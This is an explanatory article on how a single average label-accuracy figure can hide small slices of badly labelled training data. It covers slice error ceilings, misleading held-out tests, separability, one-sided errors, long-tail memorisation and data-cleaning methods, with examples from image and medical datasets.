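# Small groups of bad training data hidden by good averages

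## What does an average data-quality score leave out?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, which are examples that developers gather or buy. Sellers and researchers usually sum up the quality of the data in one figure, such as 98% of answers being correct. That figure may be accurate whether the mistakes are spread thinly throughout the data or concentrated in a small part that is mostly wrong. A model sometimes learns a false lesson from a bad part like that, and sometimes is barely affected. The average is the same either way, which is a problem for a buyer, an organisation that buys or licenses a model or dataset and has to judge it before use.

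A training example usually consists of an input and a label, which is the answer attached to that input. For example, the input might be an X-ray and the label the word "fracture". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time so that its output for each input moves closer to the label. The label is not checked against the truth during training, so if it is wrong, the model moves towards the wrong answer.

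Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. The next word serves as the label, so nobody labels the text by hand, and a false sentence works much like a wrong label. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as customer questions with good replies. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked, and developers use it to train a model to give answers more like the better ones. A label error in preference data means that the worse answer is marked as better.

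### The figures a buyer sees

Researchers have no agreed definition of data quality. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of the field, Wu (2026) notes that most use the term to mean correctness or cleanness, though some also include variety. They often measure quality through stand-ins such as readability, agreement between annotators, or perplexity (how badly a language model predicts the text).

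The most direct measure is label accuracy, the share of labels found to be right when someone re-checks them. The result depends a lot on who checks the labels and which ones they check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then paid online workers to check the flagged labels. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% in a set of quick sketches. For ImageNet, a large photo collection, the workers confirmed errors in 5.83% of images. Experts then checked some of the images the software had not flagged and found problems with about 16% of them, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%.

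Annotator agreement is cheaper to get. Several people label the same items, and the seller reports how often they match, often as Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what guessing would give. Kappa measures consistency, so two annotators who follow the same mistaken instruction will agree every time and both be wrong. Agreement also varies by topic. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-checked a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers use to test language models. Their annotators' kappa on whether a question had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and only 0.64 in human sexuality.

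Pretraining collections are too big to check document by document, so developers score the text automatically. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. Developers pick a small set of documents they consider good, take an equal number from the web, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A document's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the good set. With an ideal classifier, this equals g / (g + w), where g is how likely the document is under the good set and w is how likely it is under the web text. Developers then keep only the top-scoring fraction.

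That formula does not measure correctness. Models trained on higher-scoring text generally did better on later question-answering tests, so the method does help. But the score seems to track similarity of style or subject, as Nait Saada and colleagues conclude, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) supports them with a direct test of style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Average scores rose on all three filters tested, and roughly 5–7% of documents went from rejected to accepted. The score for one person's notes on a chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 on a five-point scale. The instructions behind one of these filters, FineWeb-Edu, award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and suitability for teaching, but not for accuracy, so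 a clearly written page of incorrect chemistry could score highly.

One exception is the filter described in *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which has a separate scale for factual accuracy. Its developers set out to keep only documents above the median on that scale and two others. But being above the median only shows how a document ranks against the rest, so a buyer can't learn the error rate from it.

### One average, many slices

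A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share something, such as a source, a patient type or a topic, whether or not anyone has named it. Suppose that the slices do not overlap and together make up the whole dataset. Write p₁ for the first slice's share of the records and e₁ for the fraction of its labels that are wrong, and so on up to slice k. The average error rate e is then

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

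Each slice counts in proportion to its size, so a small one can have a high error rate without changing the total much. A slice with share p and error rate s contributes p × s to the overall error rate e. No slice's contribution can be negative, so no single contribution can exceed the total. This means p × s ≤ e, so s ≤ e/p. An error rate also cannot exceed 1, so the ceiling on s is the lower of e/p and 1. For a dataset of 100,000 records that is 98% correct (e = 0.02), the ceiling is as follows.

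| Slice's share of the data | Records in the slice | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 4% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 20% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 40% |
| 2.5% | 2,500 | 80% |
| 2% or less | 2,000 or fewer | 100% |

If a dataset is 98% correct on average, a slice making up as much as 2% of the data could be entirely wrong. A buyer who wants a guarantee that no slice making up 1% or more of the data is over 10% wrong would need an average error rate of 0.1% or lower. Even the handwritten digits, the cleanest of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, have a higher error rate than that.

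Two hypothetical datasets, A and B, each have 100,000 records, with 2,500 from each of 40 sources. In A, 2% of the records in every source are wrong, which is 50 per source and 2,000 in total. In B, one source is 80% wrong and the other 39 have no errors, which also makes 2,000. B's bad source holds 2.5% of the data, exactly the ceiling in the table. Both datasets are 98% correct, so the average can't show whether the errors are spread evenly, as in A, or concentrated in one source, as in B.

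Some variation in error rates between sources is normal. If errors fell at random at a rate of 2%, a source of 2,500 records would have about 50 errors, give or take 7 (one standard deviation). Quality is uneven when error rates differ by more than chance would produce.

A slice reaches the ceiling only when the rest of the data has no errors. If the rest has an error rate b, the slice's error rate is (e − (1 − p)b) / p. If b is 1%, B's bad source would be 41% wrong instead of 80%, for the same 98% average.

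The exam that Gema and colleagues re-checked shows how uneven a real dataset can be. It is a test set, but the arithmetic is the same for training data. They examined 100 questions per subject and estimated that 6.49% of all questions had some fault. In virology 57 of the 100 did, and in nine subjects none did. Virology has only 166 of the exam's 14,042 questions, or 1.2%, so it adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to the average. Deleting the subject would lower the overall rate only to about 5.9%. Wrong answer keys are even more concentrated, with a rate of 1.42% overall and 33% in virology, so a little over 1% of the questions account for more than a quarter of the wrong keys.

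Larger groups can also be much worse than the average. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined 400,000 scanned documents from tobacco litigation, in 16 categories of nearly equal size. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall, but the error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. For ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the overall rate of wrong labels at 36%, with 34% for sketches and 66% for photographs from the ObjectNet dataset. The last two figures are rough because they come from one annotator's decisions on a sample of 143 images.

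An average also leaves out the direction of the errors, which can matter as much as their location. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, studied wildlife records from Kenya that feed into payments for conservation. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which was 65% higher than the score of 4.94 after experts corrected them. An average counts every mislabel as one error, but labelling cattle as a lion can add a rare species that was never there, while confusing two common, closely related species may change very little.

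### Why a held-out test can repeat the errors

Developers normally hold out part of a dataset before training and later measure how often the model's answers match the labels in that part. This test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it is much worse at detecting wrong labels, because the held-out records come from the same sources and carry the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues call it a "fallacy" to treat test labels as correct because they come from the same distribution as the training data.

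In dataset B, a test on held-out records can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and the developer holds out 10,000 records at random. About 250 come from the bad source, and 200 of those have the wrong label. A model that answers every question correctly will disagree with those 200 labels and score 98%. A second model has learned the bad source's pattern of errors and gives the wrong answer on all 250 of those records but no others. It disagrees only with the 50 correct labels among them, so it scores 99.5%, although its true accuracy is 97.5%. If the errors in dataset A are random, a model has no pattern to copy, so this reversal does not arise.

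In a similar experiment, Cook and Klawa (2025, *The Achilles' Heel of AI*) planted the same systematic errors in the training data and in the data held back for checking. They report that models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of labels wrong. They give few experimental details, and one of the two works for a data-labelling firm, so this is weak support on its own.

The naturally occurring label errors in ImageNet are better evidence. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on only the images whose labels reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 moved from last to first. But on the whole test set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged.

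On RVL-CDIP, the best reported model matches 98.8% of the test labels, yet about 10.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong. If the test set has about the same error rate as the whole dataset, a rough calculation shows that the model must be reproducing close to nine in ten of the wrong test labels. Part of this may be memorisation, since Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

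Even on a perfectly labelled test, the second model above would still score 97.5%, which looks fine, because the average combines 39 clean sources with only one bad one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, warn for this reason that held-out results can be "falsely reassuring". A buyer needs both correct labels and a separate score for each slice.

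### Wrong labels, too few examples, misleading cues

A model can fail on a slice of data whose labels are all correct. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveyed reports of models failing on particular slices and sorted the causes into wrong labels, rarity and misleading correlations. People often confuse these causes, which need different remedies.

Dataset B has wrong labels, the only fault that the e/p ceiling covers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found wrong labels in a public collection of bone X-rays, where one disease group had much poorer labels than the others. The remedy is to correct the labels or drop the records.

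When a slice has too few examples, the model can't learn it well even if every label is correct. One hip X-ray model in the same study detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases. Rarity was probably only part of the explanation, because the model detected 95.7% of another type that made up just 5%. More careful labelling would not help a slice like this, which needs more examples.

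A misleading cue is a feature that often appears with a label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. The standard example is the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors use the drain to treat the condition, and it appeared in 80% of the positive test images in a large chest X-ray collection. The model's AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain are the untreated ones, whom doctors most need to find. The remedy is to collect cases where the cue appears without the label or the label without the cue. Misleading cues are still a common reason why medical imaging systems fail on particular subsets, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

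One dataset can have several of these faults at once. Besides its wrong labels, RVL-CDIP has litigation codes stamped on 92% of its pages, and Larson and Leach could sort the documents with 69% accuracy using only features of the codes. A buyer would not learn about this problem from a seller's claim that 98%, or even 100%, of the labels are correct.

Faulty data does not always make a model fail. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 public test cases into which researchers had built one of three faults: 248 had wrong labels, 118 had rare groups and 520 had misleading correlations. On some of the slices where the trained model was expected to do poorly, it did better than it did overall.

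## Why does one group of bad examples change a model while another has no effect?

A model's answer to a new case depends mostly on which label is most common among similar training examples. A few wrong labels scattered among many right ones rarely change which label that is. But if the same number of wrong labels are concentrated among similar examples, they can outnumber the right ones there, and the model learns the wrong answer. The effect of bad examples therefore depends a lot on whether the model can distinguish them from the clean data around them, and on whether their errors are consistent.

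### Why scattered errors cancel

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compared scattered and clumped errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing 20% of the training labels each time. When the errors were scattered at random, a neural network still read close to 100% of the test digits correctly. When they fell on clumps of similar digits, with every digit in a clump given the same wrong label, accuracy dropped to about 80%. The paper's example of a clumped error is an annotator sorting cats from dogs who marks every poodle as a cat.

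The network's output for a test digit roughly matched the mix of labels on the training digits nearest to it. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no task is the majority label among the 11 nearest training examples. If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the answer is wrong about three times in 100 million. At a 20% chance it is wrong about 1.2% of the time, and at 80% it is wrong 98.8% of the time.

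Similarly, the adjustments that random wrong labels cause during training "roughly cancel out", as Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) put it in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, while those from correct labels add up. They added increasing numbers of randomly labelled examples to a clean set. With 100 random labels for every clean one, about 11% of the MNIST labels were right, compared with 10% for guessing, but the network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one. Accuracy also stayed high when they skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, as long as the right label was still the most common by at least a small margin.

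The network needed more clean data as the proportion of random labels rose. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The test was also mild, because it added wrong labels without reducing the number of clean examples, whereas every wrong label in a purchased dataset takes the place of a right one.

There is a theoretical reason for this robustness. Random flips preserve the expected ranking of candidate models, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Suppose chance flips each yes/no label with probability η, and a model's true error rate is r. The model disagrees with the recorded label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so its measured error rate is

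r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r

As long as the fraction of wrong labels, η, is below one half, the measured error rate rises with the true error rate, r, so the model that fits the noisy labels best is also most often right. With η at 20%, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% would have measured rates of 23% and 26%. The order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 3, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect.

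With enough noise, the gap becomes too small to be useful. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, trained a model to detect findings in CT scans and flipped labels at random. With 40% of labels flipped, its AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.529, barely better than guessing. By the formula, a 40% flip rate shrinks every gap to a fifth of its size, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many examples. The problem is worse for rare findings. If 5% of scans truly show a finding, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 41% of scans marked positive, and only about 7% of those marks are right. When the researchers flipped every label, the AUC was 0.135, close to the mirror image of the original score, because the model had learned the reversed answers about as well as the true ones.

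The effect of bad examples also depends on the type of model. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained several classifiers to assign short DNA fragments to one of three virus genomes, with some of the training fragments mislabelled at random. A decision tree's predictions hardly changed. The predictions of a random forest, which combines many trees, began to diverge only when about 75% of the labels were wrong. With three possible labels and evenly spread errors, the correct label stops being the most common once two thirds of the labels are wrong, so the forest held up about as long as could be expected. But a very small neural network behaved erratically at much lower error rates, and the researchers could not explain why.

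### What changes when a model can recognise the slice

Let p be a slice's share of the data and h the fraction of its labels that are flipped, and suppose that the rest of the data is clean. For any input x, the chance that its training label is wrong is

(chance that x belongs to the slice, given what x looks like) × h

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) uses this kind of breakdown to work out two extreme cases. If the input contains no information about whether an example belongs to the slice, the chance of membership is p for every input, and the model trains on an effective error rate of p × h everywhere. If the input fully reveals membership, the chance is 1 for members and 0 for everything else, so the model trains on an error rate of h inside the slice and 0 outside it.

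In dataset B, 80% of the labels from one of the 40 sources are wrong, which makes 2% of all labels wrong. A model that can't recognise the bad source learns the right answers even for that source's records, because the correct labels from the other 39 sources outnumber the wrong ones. If the model can recognise the source, it learns the wrong answers there and the right ones everywhere else. The labels are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the inputs contain something that identifies the source, such as a stamp, a template or the look of a particular scanner.

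Most real slices fall somewhere in between. In dataset B, wrong labels outnumber right ones for a given kind of input once the chance that it came from the bad source passes 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Without any clue, that chance is only 2.5%. To raise it to 62.5%, a clue has to be 65 times as common in the bad source as elsewhere. The source's own stamp would be a strong enough clue, but slightly darker images would not. If h is below 50% and the flips are random, right labels stay in the majority even in a slice that can be identified perfectly.

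Accuracy on a small slice can still fall when well under 50% of its labels are wrong. CIFAR-100 is a set of 60,000 photographs in 20 classes, each with five equally common subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the class labels alone, after giving 25% of the pictures in one subclass a random wrong class label. Each subclass makes up 1% of the data, so 0.25% of all labels were wrong. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 5 points, from 78% to 73%, while accuracy on their class, marine mammals, fell by 2. Accuracy on mountains fell by 17 points, from 90% to 73%, and on their class by 5. For mountains, this was almost as bad as deleting 75% of the pictures, which lowered accuracy by 19 points.

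Majority voting alone would not predict these losses, because 75% of the labels in the subclass were still right. The losses probably occurred because a subclass has only a few hundred training pictures, too few for the errors to cancel fully. The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain, because the experiment covered only two subclasses and the standard test set has only 100 pictures of each. The dolphin result may reflect a difference of just five pictures.

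### Errors that all point the same way

One-sided labeling errors can push the share of positive labels past 50%, while random flips in both directions only pull it towards 50%. Suppose a finding is present in 60% of a group of similar-looking scans, so yes is the best single answer for the group. If annotators record a quarter of the positives as negative, only 45% of the scans have a positive label. A model that answers yes above 50% will then answer no for the whole group, although only 15% of the labels are wrong. If the same 15% error rate applied equally to positives and negatives, 57% of the labels would be positive and the answer would still be yes.

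Losing a quarter of the positives doesn't change the model's answer in clear cases. If the finding is truly present in 95% of similar scans, 71% are still labelled positive. The answer changes only when the true share is between 50% and 67%, so the harm falls on ambiguous cases. The effect also depends on whether the model can distinguish the affected slice from the rest of the data. If all the missed positives come from a slice with 10% of the data and the model can't recognise that slice, the 60% falls only to 58.5% and the answer stays the same.

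Consistent errors also do more damage than inconsistent ones when the label is an outline drawn on an image. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) distorted the outlines of brain tumours in training scans and measured how well each model's outlines overlapped with the true ones.

| Change to the training outlines | Loss of overlap score |
|---|---|
| Large random warps | 4–6% |
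| Every outline shifted by 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Every outline shifted by 30 pixels | about 53% for three of four models, 27% for the other |
| A random part removed | none |
| The left side always removed | 5–8% |

This comparison somewhat understates the harm from random errors, because the researchers drew a new random distortion each time a scan came up in training. The model could average over many versions of the same outline, while a real dataset has only one version of each. The researchers also tried a fixed error, permanently pairing some scans with outlines from other scans, and this did far more harm than leaving those scans out.

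*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2026) found less damage overall in a more recent experiment on 500 heart ultrasound images. Random errors had little effect on a standard network. Consistent errors did more harm, especially when the altered labels always shrank the outlines or merged the heart muscle with the chamber it surrounds. However, leaving part of the main chamber unlabelled did little harm, and the network still performed well with consistent errors in up to half of the images. The researchers had picked the images to alter at random, so the data still contained correctly outlined hearts of the same kind to counteract the bad examples.

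One-sided errors can also have mild effects in other settings. In the CT experiment, Li and colleagues also recoded every label marked "uncertain" as negative, and the AUC fell only from 0.856 to 0.828. Recoding those labels at random lowered it to 0.770. Most of the uncertain cases may have been negative, in which case recoding them all as negative would have produced fewer errors than recoding them at random.

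### Testing separability directly

Separability is how well a model can tell a slice of the data from the rest. Researchers measure it by training a classifier to guess which group each record belongs to and reporting the classifier's AUC. Jones and colleagues did this for eleven combinations of medical dataset and patient group. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for guessing a patient's sex from a retinal photograph to 0.986 for guessing it from a chest X-ray.

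*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared ten models trained on the original labels with ten trained after 25% of one group's positives were relabelled as negative. Where separability (how well a model can tell the groups apart) was below 0.9, there was no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. In one chest X-ray collection split by sex, however, the group with unaltered labels also lost accuracy. The researchers suspect that the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left fewer examples for learning each rule.

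A buyer can't rely on 0.9 as a safe limit, because the datasets differed in more than separability. Every combination above 0.9 came from a chest X-ray dataset, and those have a far higher share of positive cases. In CheXpert, one of the X-ray datasets, 91.2% of the women's images are positive, so missing an extra quarter of them would lower accuracy by almost 23 points. In HAM10000, a skin image dataset, the share is 11.6%, and the same failure would lower accuracy by less than 3 points. The retina dataset has only 420 images, too few to detect a modest loss. A further test by Jones and colleagues gives better support for the mechanism. Models trained on the altered labels encoded more information about group membership in their internal features when the images contained more of it. Models trained on clean labels showed no significant link between the two.

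A study of mammograms makes a fairer comparison because it keeps the images and the task the same while changing the bad slice. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort about 192,000 images into dense and non-dense breast tissue. Each time, they chose one slice and relabelled 30% of its patients in the milder of the two dense categories as non-dense. The slice was either the images from one manufacturer's machines, which a classifier could recognise perfectly (AUC 1.00), or a random third of the images, which it could not recognise at all (AUC 0.50).

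The model gives each image a score and classifies it as "dense" if the score is above a cut-off. Developers choose the cut-off using a validation set, a held-out part of the data. Here the researchers chose it so that 10% of the non-dense validation images would be false alarms. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with validation labels that had the same errors as the training data. The last three columns below show the share of dense images in the affected slice that the model detected. The share of wrong labels is a rough calculation from the image counts.

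| Mislabelled slice | Share of data | Wrong labels in whole dataset | Detected, no errors | Detected, correct validation labels | Detected, faulty validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 4.5% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.35% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 1.2% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89% | 12% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

With correct validation labels, detection fell by less than one point for the random third, although 4.5% of all labels were wrong. It fell by 17 points for Fujifilm, with only 0.35% of all labels wrong. Overall detection in the Fujifilm case fell by about half a point, because Fujifilm machines produced only about 2.5% of the dense images.

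The training errors lowered the scores of dense images from the affected machines, whether Hologic or Fujifilm. With correct validation labels, the developer could make up for this on Hologic machines, which supply most of the data, by lowering the cut-off. When the errors were in Fujifilm images, the cut-off hardly moved even with correct validation labels, because it depends almost entirely on Hologic images. Fujifilm's false alarms also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so a separate cut-off for its machines might have recovered some of the missed cases.

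When dense validation images are wrongly labelled "non-dense", the cut-off is set too high, because each one the model correctly calls dense counts as a false alarm. About a fifth of the Hologic images labelled non-dense were really dense, twice the allowed false-alarm rate. To stay within that limit, the cut-off had to rise until the model missed almost half of the dense Hologic images. The study tested only one dataset, one error rate, one direction of error, and perfect or zero separability, so it can't show how quickly the harm grows as a slice becomes easier to recognise.

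Software that repairs labels can fail on a bad slice for the same reason that a model does. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method that corrects labels by looking at similar examples. Their data included Waterbirds, pictures mostly of water birds on water and land birds on land, with small groups of birds on the opposite background. When they raised the error rate in those small groups from 10% to 60%, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most of the similar examples also have the wrong label. The researchers' own method, which compares the training pictures with a small set of correctly labelled ones, still scored 78.3%.

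### What a buyer would need to know besides the error rate

Separability is relatively easy to check because it doesn't require correct labels. A buyer who has the inputs and knows where each record came from can train a classifier to guess the source. For a small slice, AUC is not enough on its own. In dataset B, it would be more useful to count the bad source's records that the classifier assigns to that source with more than 62.5% confidence. A high count would be a warning but not proof of harm, since a model trained for another task may not learn to use the same clues.

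A low figure doesn't prove the data is good either. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled a random third of the mammograms and used faulty validation labels, detection fell to about 83% in all three thirds, so comparing the thirds would not reveal the problem. Only testing against correct labels reveals the loss, so a buyer needs to know who labelled the validation set.

The buyer also needs to know the direction of the errors, so someone has to re-check records from the slice and count missed positives and false positives separately. A 15% error rate consisting only of missed positives is more worrying than 15% split evenly, especially if many of the cases are ambiguous. The number of correctly labelled records of the same kind also matters, because they can offset the errors. If a hospital's scans resemble those from other hospitals and its errors are a mix of missed and false positives,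 a 30% error rate there may do little harm. The same rate is a reason to relabel the scans before training if they come from a scanner that no other hospital uses and every error is a missed tumour.

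## Why do errors among rare cases do more damage?

A model can learn the right answer for a common kind of case even if a few labels are wrong, because many others are correct. A rare kind may have only one or two examples in the dataset. If one of those has the wrong label, there may be nothing to outweigh it, and the model can get every future case of that kind wrong. Data cleaning doesn't reliably help, because software that looks for labeling mistakes often can't distinguish them from rare examples with correct labels.

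### Learning from a single example

The idea comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which sets out to explain why accurate neural networks fit almost all of their training labels, including obviously wrong ones. The traditional view was that fitting wrong labels is a fault developers should remove by tuning.

Feldman's explanation starts from the long tail, the many kinds of case that each appear only a few times in a dataset. Bird photographs, for example, cover many species, angles and settings, and most combinations are rare. Feldman assumes that a model often can't work out the right label for a rare kind from the rest of the data. In that case, if the kind appears only once, the model can get it right only by memorising that example's label.

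He defines memorisation as the change in the chance of predicting an example's label when the example is included in training:

memorisation = P(model gives the label, trained with the example) − P(model gives the label, trained without it)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, because training is partly random. Suppose there are ten classes, and the model can only guess an example's label if it wasn't trained on that example, but always gives the label if it was. The example's score is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A typical photograph of a cat would score close to 0, because the model can learn the label from the other cat photographs.

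Suppose a dataset of n examples contains only one example of a particular kind. If that kind makes up about 1/n of future cases, memorising the example raises accuracy by up to about 1/n. If the kind never recurs, memorising it gains nothing. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, so the best strategy is to memorise every lone example. This includes mislabelled ones, because the label on a lone example is the best guess available as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label.

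Errors on rare kinds of examples can add up. Feldman considered a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best possible model has an error rate of about 15%, and a model that merely guesses on those lone examples does about 7 percentage points worse. This difference almost disappears if no kinds have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the argument applies only to data that includes such rare kinds.

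A small example shows why the number of similar cases matters. A yes-or-no task has three kinds of case, with 1, 3 and 300 training examples. All cases of a kind have the same true answer, but one training example of each kind has the wrong label. One simple model memorises the training data and copies the label of the most similar example. Another gives the most common label among the training examples of that kind.

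| Examples of the kind, one mislabelled | New cases wrong, copying the most similar example | New cases wrong, taking the majority | Further wrong labels needed to overturn the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | about 33% | 0% | 1 |
| 300 | about 0.3% | 0% | 150 |

When one of three examples is mislabeled, the majority is still right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than when one of 300 is. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong at random and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Two yes labels and one no label make yes 98% likely, the same as a single yes label would, because the wrong label cancels one of the right ones. With 299 yes labels and one no label, yes is practically certain.

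The damage is severe for the affected kind of case but barely changes average accuracy. In Feldman's example, a kind that appears once in the training data makes up, on average, about 0.47/50,000 of future cases, so it would take roughly a thousand wrong labels on such examples to lower overall accuracy by one percentage point.

### What happens when memorised examples are removed

Feldman's argument was purely theoretical. Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining a network many times without each example, or millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training data, so each example was left out for about 30% of the networks. They estimated an example's memorisation score by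 taking the share of networks trained with it that predicted its label, then subtracting the share of networks trained without it that did so. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training example affected accuracy on each test image.

About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but the deleted group included mislabelled images and outliers, whose removal should have been harmless or even helpful.

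In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

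Some of this effect comes from duplicates. CIFAR-100 contains many near-identical images, and a network that has memorised one will recognise its copy. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of the pairs behind them looked alike but did not come from the same set.

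Later work mostly supports the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found the same pattern in three language tasks, where removing the most memorised examples hurt performance markedly more than removing random ones. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) compared a deep network with a simple linear model. Deleting the deep network's most memorised examples reduced its advantage, as the theory predicts, but only slightly.

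Memorising less sometimes improves a model. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image a random extra label, which a network can predict only by memorising the image. They then penalised the network when these labels could be predicted. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that memorising helps when the training data has too few examples of some kinds of case.

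*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. That probably depends a lot on how often a model can infer a rare case's label from other kinds of cases. Feldman's basic model largely rules out such inference.

A wrong label on a rare example might also harm predictions on other kinds of examples. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) analysed a linear model in which every case combines several features. The model could learn many features from a single appearance and then handle new combinations of them. When the labels contained random errors, the proven upper limit on the model's error grew roughly in proportion to the number of rare features in the new case. A case with four rare features could therefore have about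 four times as much error from this source as a case with one. The result covers random numerical errors in a very simple model, so it is only suggestive for real networks.

### How cleaning can remove the tail

Many cleaning methods use a model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the label. They drop or relabel the examples with the highest loss, because the output of a model trained on mostly correct data tends to differ from wrong labels. But loss is also high for correct examples of a kind the model hasn't learned yet. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training.

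Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* with two classes, one of which has 10% of the data. They mislabelled five examples in each class and used a detector to pick the ten most suspicious. All ten came from the small class, so the detector missed every error in the large class and flagged at least five correct examples. After calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, the detector did better and flagged examples in both classes. Calibrated detectors also did better on a benchmark of 19 real datasets.

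This problem can leave a model unable to recognise whole classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested Co-teaching, a method that trains two networks side by side, each picking low-loss examples for the other to learn from. The test used DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes, with about 20% of the training labels replaced by plausible wrong ones. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image in two of the small classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training on the same faulty labels.

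When half the labels were wrong, Co-teaching scored 66% overall and ordinary training scored 55%, but Co-teaching did worse on most classes other than the largest. A buyer comparing only the averages would choose Co-teaching without seeing this.

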